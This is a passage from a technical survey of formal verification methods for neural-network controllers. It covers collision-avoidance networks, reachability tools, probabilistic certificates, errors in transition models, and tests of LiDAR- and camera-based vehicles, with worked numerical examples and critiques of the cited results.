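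5. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, make the grid finer and try again.

The first attempt used a grid spacing of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces. Even this coarse grid was enough to find real collisions.

In the encounter where the intruder comes up from behind, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100. The networks output no turn commands for seven seconds, then command right turns until the two are 254 feet apart, which counts as a collision because it is less than 500 feet. Without the system there would have been no collision. Other cases are closer to the limit. In the one at 964 feet per second, the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart.

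The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the system's instructions and an intruder flying straight, so the fault must lie in the system's own decisions. The result doesn't show how often such encounters would occur in real traffic, and it concerns an early prototype.

Random simulation would also have shown that the prototype was unsafe, but only at lower speeds. When the aircraft flew level, each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions. The fastest aircraft in those collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found a collision in level flight at 882 feet per second.

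Bak and Tran also compared their method with an earlier analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. With both speeds fixed, that analysis divided the state space into 74 million cells and took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, the backward method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. It needed only 38,400 pieces because the collision states fill a far smaller region than all possible encounters. However, the backward method's proof covers the system with rounding rather than the original network, which the cell method does cover.

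### What current tools handle

All four tools in the newest edition of the closed-loop competition, which Sasaki and colleagues published in July 2026, use mechanisms described above or closely related ones.

| Tool | Bounds on the policy | Bounds on the motion |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | reachable sets for linear and nonlinear equations |
| CROWN-Reach | linear functions from CROWN | Taylor models, with splitting of the starting set |
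| immrax | linear functions from CROWN | embedding systems for boxes or polytopes |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |

A zonotope is a centre point plus a set of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of those numbers, so its sides can curve. CROWN-Reach keeps the linear functions and the Taylor models connected as formulas, which preserves the link between state and action.

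The benchmarks have few state variables, and the tools start from small boxes of initial states. In TORA, listed in the table below, the controller must steady a cart on a spring by rotating a weight.

| Benchmark | State variables | Width of the starting set | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 20 and 1 in position, 0.2 in speed, accelerations fixed | 50 in 5 seconds |
| TORA, ReLU policy | 4 | 0.1 in every variable | 20 in 20 seconds |
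| TORA, smooth policies | 4 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 10 in 5 seconds |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.05 in position, 0.01 in heading and speed | 50 in 10 seconds |

With the ReLU policy, TORA must keep every variable between −2 and 2. Covering that region with starting boxes of the given size would take 40⁴, or 2.56 million, proofs. Another benchmark, the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance system, has only three continuous state variables but switches between nine networks, depending on the previous advisory.

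Sasaki and colleagues don't rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. The 12 benchmarks are the same as in the previous edition, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), so this edition adds no larger problems. The tools also don't all analyse the same closed loop. The benchmarks specify a policy that acts at fixed intervals and holds its action in between, but immrax supports only policies that react continuously. For TORA, where the policy acts once per second, a proof from immrax would therefore cover a controller that responds to the cart's motion during each second, which the specified controller does not do.

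## Environments with random transitions

When the transition model gives a probability for each next state, a verifier can bound the probability of failure from every starting state, or prove that the system reaches its goal with probability 1. One very unlikely failing run therefore need not count as a refutation. Reaching the goal with probability 1 still allows runs that never reach it, provided their total probability is 0, just as a fair coin could come up tails forever.

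### From a decision process to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy settles that choice in every state, the process becomes a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state.

Suppose a robot carries a load from a depot (A) to a goal (G), usually through a wet corridor (B), where it may fall (F). In the corridor it can drive fast or slowly, and at low speed it often has to turn back.

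| State and action | to A | to B | to G | to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, drive | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, fast | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, slow | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

Let the policy always choose "slow", and write a and b for the probabilities that the robot ever falls, starting from A and from B. Then

a = 0.8b and b = 0.03 + 0.5a,

which gives a = 0.04 and b = 0.05. Each slow crossing carries a risk of only 3 per cent, but the robot may need several attempts. If the policy always chooses "fast", a is 0.08.

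The known probabilities are the coefficients of these equations. Larger chains have one equation per state, and programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, build and solve the equations. They first set the probability of failure to 0 for every state from which failure is impossible. Without this step, a state that only leads back to itself would give the equation c = c, which any number satisfies.

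For a fixed horizon, the same equations work as a recursion. From A, the robot falls within two steps with probability 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 and within four steps with probability 0.0336. This probability approaches 0.04 as the horizon grows.

A policy may also choose its actions at random. If it drives fast a quarter of the time, the chance of falling during one crossing is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0475, and a rises to about 0.054. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds this kind of chain for trained policies.

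### Recurrent policies as finite controllers

A recurrent policy doesn't give a finite chain, because its action also depends on a hidden state with infinitely many possible values. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) replaces this hidden state with a finite memory. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), several states can give the agent the same observation. The paper's POMDPs have finitely many states and observations, and the verifier knows all the probabilities.

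The replacement is a finite-state controller with a fixed set of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probability of each action, and the controller then moves to another node. In one example, three states look the same to the agent, which must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always chooses "up" succeeds with probability 1/3, but a two-node controller that alternates between "up" and "down" meets the requirement.

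To get such a controller from a trained network and check it, they proceed as follows.

1. Insert a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This allows at most 3ᴮ different memories, or 27 for B = 3.
2. Run the modified policy in the POMDP and record every change from one rounded memory to the next, together with the action and observation.
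3. Build the controller from this record, with one node for each rounded memory that occurred. The network's output layer supplies the action probabilities.
4. Combine the controller with the POMDP. Each state of the resulting Markov chain is a pair of an environment state and a memory node.
5. Solve the chain's equations with PRISM and compare the result with the requirement.

If the controller fails, Carr and colleagues look at its action probabilities in the states responsible. Nearly even probabilities suggest that the network has seen too few such situations, so they retrain it on runs that start there. If the controller chooses firmly but wrongly, they allow it more memory nodes. (The paper's outline reverses these two remedies, but its detailed description and worked example agree on this version.)

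In the navigation tests, an agent had to cross a square grid while avoiding fixed and randomly moving obstacles.

| Side of grid | States | Memory nodes | Probability of success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 0.92 | 160 |
| 5 | 625 | 8 | 0.95 | 312 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8 | 0.90 | 2,561 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 9 | 0.98 | 8,173 |

PRISM's POMDP solver, which searches for a good policy directly, took 1,035 seconds on the smallest grid and ran out of memory on the others. Carr and colleagues say their results are within 2 per cent of the best known values, which is roughly true of their smallest problems, where the aim was a low expected cost. But on a maze with 23 states and a grid with 25, their costs were 10 and 9 per cent higher than another solver's.

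The number of states is the fourth power of the grid's side, which fits a state that records the positions of the agent and an obstacle. The memory multiplies this number, so the largest chain can have up to 1.44 million pairs. A complicated temporal-logic property adds a third factor, because the verifier translates it into an automaton that tracks how much of the formula a run has satisfied. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

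The proof covers the extracted controller, not the recurrent network. Two hidden states that round to the same node may lead the network to different actions, and Carr and colleagues give no bound on that difference. Someone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the controller in place of the network. This is reasonable if the controller performs well, and it makes the method usable for any recurrent architecture. Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling covers the network itself, but only for ReLU networks and a fixed number of steps.

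### Intervals of probability for continuous states

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep both the network and the continuous state space. Their environments are known and deterministic, and the randomness comes from the policy, which draws its action from probabilities that the network computes. (In earlier work of 2020, they handled policies whose chosen actions could fail at random.)

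The method groups states into polyhedra, called abstract states. The policy's action probabilities vary within an abstract state, so the verifier computes an interval for each one. The network first gives every action a score, and a function called softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax isn't piecewise linear, so Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer programming only to find the lowest and highest score of each action. Suppose one action scores between 1 and 2 and the only other action scores between 0 and 0.5. The first action is most likely when its score is 2 and the other is 0, which gives 0.88. It is least likely at 1 and 0.5, which gives 0.62. (For the upper bound, the printed formula uses 1 minus the other action's lowest score instead of the lowest score itself. If both scores were exactly 0, this would give an upper bound of 0.27 on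 a probability of 0.5.)

The result is an interval Markov decision process, whose transitions have probability ranges. To bound the risk, the verifier assumes the worst value in each range at every step. In the corridor example, suppose the policy drives fast with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The worst case is 0.3, so the bound on the risk from A is 0.057. If the true value is always 0.1, the actual risk is 0.046. To reduce this gap, the method samples the policy at 1,000 points in an abstract state and splits the state where the action probabilities change most. It keeps splitting until every interval is narrower than a chosen limit.

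Bacci and Parker tested three agents and, in some runs, saved time by merging a new abstract state into an earlier one that contained it.

| Agent | Steps | Abstract states | Interval limit | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | rectangles, merged | 0.1 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | octagons, merged | 0.1 | 0 | 33 |
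| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles, merged | 0.5 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, not merged | 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles, merged | 0.5 | 0.057 | 71 |

The two ball results concern the same agent, which never fails within 20 steps, so the 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction. For cruise control, the true worst-case risk is at most 0.031 and could be 0. A high bound from this method is therefore weak evidence that an agent is dangerous. The horizons are short because most were the longest the method could handle within three hours.

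### Certificates of arrival

A certificate is a function over states that lets a verifier prove something about all future steps by checking one step from each state. For random systems, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, use a ranking supermartingale, a tool that computer scientists first developed to prove that randomised programs terminate. It is a function V that satisfies two conditions for some fixed ε > 0:

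- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
- At every state outside the goal, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε.

In a small system based on an example in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026), the system always moves from q₀ to q₁. From q₁ it moves to the goal q₂ with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays. The expected number of steps to the goal, V, is 101 from q₀, 100 from q₁ and 0 from q₂. These values are a certificate with ε = 1 because the expected value of V falls by 1 with each step before the goal. From q₀, V falls from 101 to 100. From q₁, its expected next value is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, which is 1 less than 100.

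To see why such a function forces arrival, let T be the number of steps until a run reaches the goal, and hold V fixed from then on. Before arrival, V falls by at least ε per step on average. After i steps, its expected value is therefore at most

V(x₀) − ε [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > i − 1)],

since only the runs that are still on their way at a given step contribute to the fall. V is never negative, so the sum in brackets can't exceed V(x₀)/ε, however large i becomes. That is only possible if P(T > i) shrinks to 0, which means that the system arrives with probability 1. The infinite sum also equals the expected value of T, so V(x₀)/ε is an upper bound on the expected arrival time. In the example, this bound is exactly 101.

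The probability that arrival takes t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt). This bound can be very loose. For 1,010 steps from q₀ it gives 10 per cent, while the true figure is about 0.004 per cent. Lechner and colleagues also give a bound that shrinks exponentially with t, for systems whose state moves only a limited distance per step. This second bound can't hold in general as they state it, because multiplying V by a large constant would tighten it without changing the system. The inequality they rely on needs a limit on how far V, not the state, can change in one step.

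Checking the certificate requires knowing the number 0.01, and Akshay and colleagues prove that no sampling budget based only on the system's size can substitute for knowing it. They also show that a finite system has such a certificate exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. In that case, the expected times to reach the goal are always a valid certificate, and a computer can find them by solving linear equations.

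Training an agent can produce similar numbers. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it arrives, and later points count in full. The value of a state (the total reward the agent expects from there) is then minus the expected arrival time. Reversing the sign gives 101, 100 and 0 in the example. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this connection, using rewards for visits to one set of states and penalties for visits to another. A network's learned value function is only an estimate, so a verifier would still have to check it.

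### Certificates that allow some risk

The robot in the wet corridor has no ranking supermartingale for its goal, because a robot that has fallen never arrives. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, change the conditions so that they prove arrival without failure with probability at least p. V must still be non-negative, and it must also satisfy the following:

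- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least ε on average at every state outside the goal where it is below 1/(1 − p).

For the slow robot starting at A, take p = 0.95, so the threshold is 20. The values V(A) = 1, V(B) = 1.15, V(G) = 0 and V(F) = 20 satisfy all the conditions. The expected next value is 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92 from A and 0.5 × 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.1 from B. The expected value of V therefore falls by at least 0.05 from each of these states, which proves that the robot succeeds with probability at least 95 per cent; the actual probability is 96 per cent.

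The proof treats V like a gambler's money. A gambler who starts with 1 euro, can't go into debt and never has better than fair odds will reach 20 euros with probability at most 1/20. Similarly, V starts at 1 or less and reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. Because V falls by ε on average, the runs that stay below this threshold all reach the goal, apart from a set with probability 0. The guarantee has no time limit, unlike Bacci and Parker's bounds. The proof doesn't work for p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because the threshold would be infinite.

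### Training a network to be the certificate

When states are continuous, the verifier cannot find V by solving one equation per state. Lechner and colleagues instead represent V as a neural network and alternate between training and checking it.

1. The learner samples possible next states from each point of a grid and trains V to fall on average.
2. The checker calculates an upper bound on the expected next value of V at every grid point. It requires this bound to be below V(x) by more than a margin τK.
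3. If every point passes, V is a certificate. If not, the learner receives more samples at the points that failed, and training resumes.

The margin extends the result from the grid to all the states in between. Every state is within distance τ of a grid point, and K limits how quickly the fall in V can change with distance. K depends on the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the environment, which limit how much each function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

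In step 2, the checker uses the known noise distribution. It divides the range of the noise into cells, finds an upper bound on the next value of V for each cell, and weights each bound by the cell's probability. If three cells have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and bounds 3, 2 and 4, the expected next value of V is at most 2.75. Samples wouldn't be enough for the checker, because an average over samples gives only a statistical estimate. The learner can safely use samples, since a wrong estimate in training leads to at most another round.

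Lechner and colleagues tested two systems, aiming to prove that the state always returns to a small region around the origin. Each system had two state variables and a policy with two layers of 128 ReLUs. A linear system took four rounds and 559 seconds, and a pendulum with random disturbances took two rounds and 176 seconds. The researchers assumed that the state can't leave the region once it is inside, so the certificate proves only that the state reaches the region.

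Like other divisions of the state space into cells, the grid grows rapidly with the number of state variables. At the linear system's τ of 0.002, a grid over two state variables needs about 100,000 points, and one over four would need about 40 billion.

### Logarithmic certificates

Proving a very high success probability also requires the checker to use an extremely fine grid, because V must be steep. For 99.9999 per cent, V must rise from at most 1 at the initial states to at least a million at the unsafe states. If these sets are 0.5 apart, V has a Lipschitz constant of at least about two million.

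Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. Write W for this logarithm. It must be at most 0 at the start and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) at the unsafe states, which is 13.8 for a probability of 99.9999 per cent. Over a distance of 0.5, a Lipschitz constant of about 28 can be enough. The condition on the average fall becomes

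ln E[exp(W(next state))] ≤ W(x) − ε.

The expectation E still accounts for the transition probabilities. In an example for 99.99 per cent, this form allows grid points to be more than 60 times as far apart in each dimension, so a system with two variables needs less than 1/3,600 as many points.

Badings and colleagues also tighten the bound on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies together the largest possible effect of each layer, even if the neurons that respond most in one layer have little influence on the next. They instead give each neuron a weight that reflects its influence. They also use the fact that a ReLU is half the identity function plus half the absolute value, which lets them multiply some layers' matrices exactly before bounding the result. In a small example, the bound falls from 10 to 4.

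The table compares the highest probability each version could prove on tasks with two state variables. A version counted as successful if at least eight of ten attempts finished within 30 minutes. The older version is the paper's own implementation of the method of Žikelić and colleagues.

| Task | Older version | With both improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
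| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |

With three state variables, the new method proved 99.9999 per cent for one system in 454 seconds and 99.99 per cent for another in 400 seconds. With four variables, it proved up to 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

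The learner adjusts the policy along with the certificate, so these times don't measure how long it takes to verify a fixed agent, and the final proof may apply to a different policy from the initial one. When Badings and colleagues started from policies trained by four other algorithms, the loop usually still succeeded at 99.9999 per cent, but no single choice of training settings worked for every task.

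All these certificates depend on correct equations and a correct noise distribution. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, objects that such methods need an accurate model, need fully known dynamics or fail to scale to large problems. The million-to-one guarantees are especially sensitive to model errors. If the model omits a gust that causes a crash once in ten thousand runs, the real failure rate is about a hundred times the proved limit. Badings and colleagues leave the effect of errors in the dynamics to future work.

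## Where the transition model comes from and what its errors do

A proof about a closed loop applies only to the transition model used in the proof, as with the pendulum network of Akintunde and colleagues. Extending the proof to a real machine requires a bound on how far the model's predicted next state can be from the actual one, for every state and action that can occur. The verifier can then add this error to the model as a disturbance.

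### Four sources of a model

Physical laws give the form of the equations. An engineer can also use them to identify what a model leaves out and sometimes to calculate how much the omission matters. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, modelled a small racing car with the "bicycle" equations, which merge each pair of wheels into one. They dropped the slip angle, which is the angle between where the car points and where it moves, because most verification tools can't handle the inverse tangent in its formula. At the largest steering angle, 15 degrees, that formula gives a slip of about 7.6 degrees. The team saw no significant difference in the model's predictions, but this result comes from their recordings and does not bound the error.

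A simulator's source code is an exact model if the agent will only run in that simulator. In mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a weak engine must build up momentum between two hills, the update rule in the code defines the environment, so the only errors come from translating the rule and from rounding. If the agent will control a real machine, the simulator is an approximation built from physical equations and equations fitted to data. Reading the code reveals the simulator's assumptions but doesn't bound how far its predictions can be from the machine's behavior.

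Fitted equations have coefficients chosen to reproduce recorded motion, as in Ivanov and colleagues' model of their car's motor. The remaining mismatch is evidence of the size of the model's error, but only at the recorded states. Bounding the error elsewhere requires an assumption about how quickly it can change. Suppose the error is at most r at every recorded point and changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every relevant point lies within distance τ of a recorded one. Then the error is at most r + Kτ at every relevant point. Checkers for neural certificates use the same argument, but their K comes from known functions. Here K also depends on the machine's own behaviour, so nobody can calculate it from a finite set of recordings.

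A learned neural network makes this problem worse, since it can fit the recordings closely and still be far off between them. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys learned models that predict the consequences of actions and argues that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. Training a policy inside the model may even steer it toward the rare states where the model's error is large. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly on data from a warehouse's main corridor. The model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, so the robot takes it, but forklifts that never appeared in the data also drive there.

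### How a one-step error grows

Let f be the closed loop according to the model and g the real closed loop. Two limits are needed:

- |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ e at every state x that a real run can visit.
- |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for any two states x and y, so the loop stretches distances by at most a factor of L.

Start both loops in the same state, and let dₖ be the distance between them after k steps. In the next step, the real state x moves to g(x) and the model's state y moves to f(y). Comparing both with f(x) gives

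|g(x) − f(y)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ e + L dₖ.

The distance is therefore at most e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. Adding up the series gives

dₖ ≤ e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply ke if L = 1. For a one-step error of 0.01, the bounds are as follows.

| L | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

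If L is below 1, the loop brings nearby states closer together, and the error never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 in the first row. If L is above 1, even a very accurate model becomes useless over long runs. L depends on the policy as well as the machine, so two policies for the same machine can tolerate very different amounts of model error.

The running example shows both kinds of behaviour. Its loop, x′ = x − 0.5 max(0, x), keeps negative states the same distance apart and halves the distance between positive ones. If the model can be wrong by up to 0.1 per step, the lowest reachable state after k steps is −1 − 0.1k. The property "x stays at or above −1.5" therefore holds for five steps and fails at the sixth, when x can reach −1.6. Without the error, it would hold forever. The policy keeps correcting positive errors but never corrects negative ones, so the highest reachable state falls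 from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and approaches 0.2.

One could verify the error-free model and require a safety margin of dₖ. This method is sound but often loose, because the formula applies the worst L everywhere. After six steps, the model's highest state is about 0.02 and the margin is 0.6, so the bound is 0.62. Adding the disturbance to the loop at every step gives a tighter bound of 0.21. The bounded noise in Reach-LP can represent model error in this way.

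### Learned dynamics and their error bounds

Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, verify a policy against a neural network that has learned the dynamics. They hold back some of the recorded transitions, measure the network's errors on them and derive lower and upper limits on the error in each state variable. These limits form a box D. They assume that the real change of state is always the network's prediction plus some error in D.

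To find the unsafe starting states, let l be a function that is positive outside an obstacle and zero or negative inside it. For each state s, let V(s) be the lowest value of l that a run from s can reach in the given time if the error always takes its most harmful value. A starting state s is safe if V(s) is above 0, provided D is right. V solves a partial differential equation of the Hamilton–Jacobi type. A program solves this equation numerically, working backwards from the obstacle. The most harmful error is easy to find because each of its components is at one end of its range, depending on whether V rises or falls in that direction.

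This method can represent sets of any shape, so it avoids the overestimate that comes from enclosing them in boxes. But computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the software that Gupta and Hwang adapted has handled at most about ten. They tested the method on a simulated ground robot and aerial vehicle, each with two obstacles. Both policies were trained with a cost function that penalised collisions, but the analysis found both unsafe. Working backwards, it found that no starting state could lead to one obstacle and identified those that could lead to the other. An operator could then use the policy from the remaining starting states.

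All of this depends on D, which Gupta and Hwang estimate with an existing technique and describe as a high-confidence bound. The confidence is statistical and applies to transitions like those in the held-out data. If the policy reaches states that the data barely cover, the model's errors there may lie outside D. D can't allow for this because it is a single box for the whole state space.

A Gaussian process model returns a mean and a standard deviation for each prediction. The deviation grows with distance from the data, so the error set can be narrow in familiar regions and wide elsewhere. Gupta and Hwang cite reachability analysis with Gaussian processes from 2014. The model's error intervals are reliable only if the modeller's prior assumptions, especially about how smooth the dynamics are, suit the real system. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement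 Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, note that Gaussian processes require some domain knowledge, and object that learning accurate dynamics with any type of model becomes computationally infeasible in complex environments.

A fully Bayesian method assigns a probability to each of many possible models, given the data. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues favour this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) because many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. Exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, so a neural network or a sampling procedure has to approximate it, which adds another error. The guarantee also depends on the prior. If the prior gives the true dynamics zero probability, the posterior will too, however much data is collected.

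Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for combining a proof with a statistical error bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. The rule requires the probability of error at each step to be at most ε given that no error has occurred so far. If ε bounds only the overall probability of error at each step, without that condition, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is 0 after 1,000 steps.

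### Several candidate models

Another way to handle uncertainty about the model is to write several candidate models and take only actions that are safe under all of them. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) build each candidate from differential equations, a control program and a machine-checked proof that the program keeps the system safe if the equations are right. They generate new candidates by editing all three parts together, for example by adding a noise term or letting a fixed obstacle move in a circle. Software then derives two run-time checks from each candidate. One tests whether the candidate permits a proposed action, and the other tests whether an observed change of state is possible under its equations.

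The agent repeats the following steps while it learns:

1. Find the actions that every remaining candidate permits, and choose one.
2. Carry it out and observe the next state.
3. Discard any candidate under which that change was impossible.

The main theorem assumes that one candidate model is accurate. That model never fails its own check, so the agent never discards it and only takes actions that it permits. The safety proof for that model therefore applies to the real run. The theorem also requires at least one action that all remaining candidates permit. Such an action becomes harder to find as the candidates become more varied.

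Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its braking deceleration is 4, 6 or 8 metres per second squared in three candidate models. The stopping distance, v²/(2B) for speed v and deceleration B, is then 50, 33 or 25 metres. At first the agent must start braking 50 metres before an obstacle. If an early test of the brakes shows a deceleration of 8, the agent discards the other two models and can wait until it is 25 metres from the obstacle.

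Suppose the road is icy and the true deceleration is 2 metres per second squared. No candidate model is accurate, and the checks detect this as soon as the car brakes. By then the car is 50 metres from the obstacle and needs 100 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 14 metres per second. Run-time checks can refute a model only after a transition has contradicted it, which may be too late.

Fulton and Platzer simulated a cruise control system in which an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. Their agent had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method based on a single model had 204. The true factor was among the candidates, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test its main assumption.

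### A verified car in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues tested how well a proof carries over to a physical machine. Their one-tenth-scale racing car drives around a square of hallways at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor is a laser scanner (LiDAR), which sends out a fan of rays and measures the distance to the first obstacle on each. A neural network uses these distances to steer. The observation function is geometric, since the car's position and heading determine which wall each ray hits and how far away it is.

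The team trained 12 controllers with 21 rays each, half using the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and half using TD3. The property to verify was that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during seven seconds, long enough to take it around one corner, from any start in a 20-centimetre range. The tool Verisig proved this for seven controllers, but it had to split the starting range into 40 to 100 pieces, and each piece took between one and two and a half hours on average. Verisig ran out of time on four other controllers and crashed on one.

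Analysing the neural network took only about a tenth of the computing time. The laser model was much harder to analyse, because a small uncertainty in the car's position can make it unclear which wall a ray hits, and the tool must analyse each possibility separately. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the tool could handle only about 40.

The researchers then ran each controller ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with nothing covered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. The table shows the totals.

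| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, nothing covered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

In the unmodified hallway, one verified controller completed none of its 10 runs safely and another completed only 2. The training algorithm made far more difference there than the proof. When the surfaces were covered, controllers without a proof did just as well as verified ones, so the counts don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in that setting.

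The crashes came from the observation function. When a ray bounces off a reflective surface, the scanner receives no usable return and reports the maximum distance, so the reading looks like a gap in the wall. The team reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. One verified DDPG controller was then safe in 24 per cent of simulated runs and one verified TD3 controller in 83 per cent. The team tried but failed to train a controller that could cope with the missing rays.

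A small error bound would not have covered this fault, because a reflection can make the scanner report its five-metre maximum when the true distance is one metre. If the model allowed an error that large on every ray, almost any scan would be possible at any position, and no useful property could be proved.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, instead model the fault. They keep the geometric model and add a classifier, trained on recordings from the real car, that predicts which rays will reflect. The combined model sets those rays to the maximum distance. They then verify the car with this noise model and an additional component that cleans up each scan before the controller uses it.

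Waite and colleagues judge a noise model by comparing the controller's outputs on real and modelled scans. If the model puts a fault on the ray next to the one with the real fault, the scans look very different, but the steering may hardly change. Such tests could yield a statistical bound on the steering error, but the researchers leave using it in the proof to future work. Their proof therefore covers the reflections that the classifier predicts, which may not include all those that occur.

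### Cameras

Geometry provides a first approximation for a laser scanner, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues write that no established method can describe the range of images a camera-based system might encounter.

The usual substitute is an image generator, which *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied to the taxiing aircraft. The generator takes extra numbers, called latents, that vary its pictures. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that designers choose latents to produce diverse pictures, whereas verification requires a tight set of realistic ones. Any looseness in that set enters the analysis again at every step.

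Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, tie each latent to a physical quantity such as the lighting, so a range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions. In their main test, a car must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 picture, and another sets the braking force 20 times per second. Akinwande et al. divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and either prove each cell safe or find a run starting there that fails.

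| Picture model | Similarity to unseen frames (1 = identical) | Proved safe | Failing run found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing greyscale generator | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Their colour model | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Settling all 3,868 greyscale cells that an earlier method had left undecided is a clear advance in verification. But this complete result is for the greyscale pictures, which are less faithful. In the colour test, the team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. They had also replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator with one that is easier to verify but has more than twice the average error, 0.38 metres instead of 0.17.

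These proofs may not hold on a real road, because the picture model only approximates the frames it learned from, and those frames come from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues measure the approximation error on unseen frames and state that no formal guarantee connects the picture model to the camera.

Verification can leave out images by treating the vision system as a source of state estimates with bounded error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes the worst possible error within that bound at every moment. The analysis becomes much simpler, but someone still has to justify the bound for every scene the camera may record.

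Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate the errors from data. They divide the states into tiles, count how often the vision system reports each error in each tile, and put confidence intervals around the frequencies. This gives an interval Markov decision process of the kind that Bacci and Parker use. Its guarantee is that, with a stated confidence in the data, the system is safe with at least a stated probability. For a new environment, they collect new runs and calculate how likely the new frequencies are to lie within the old intervals.

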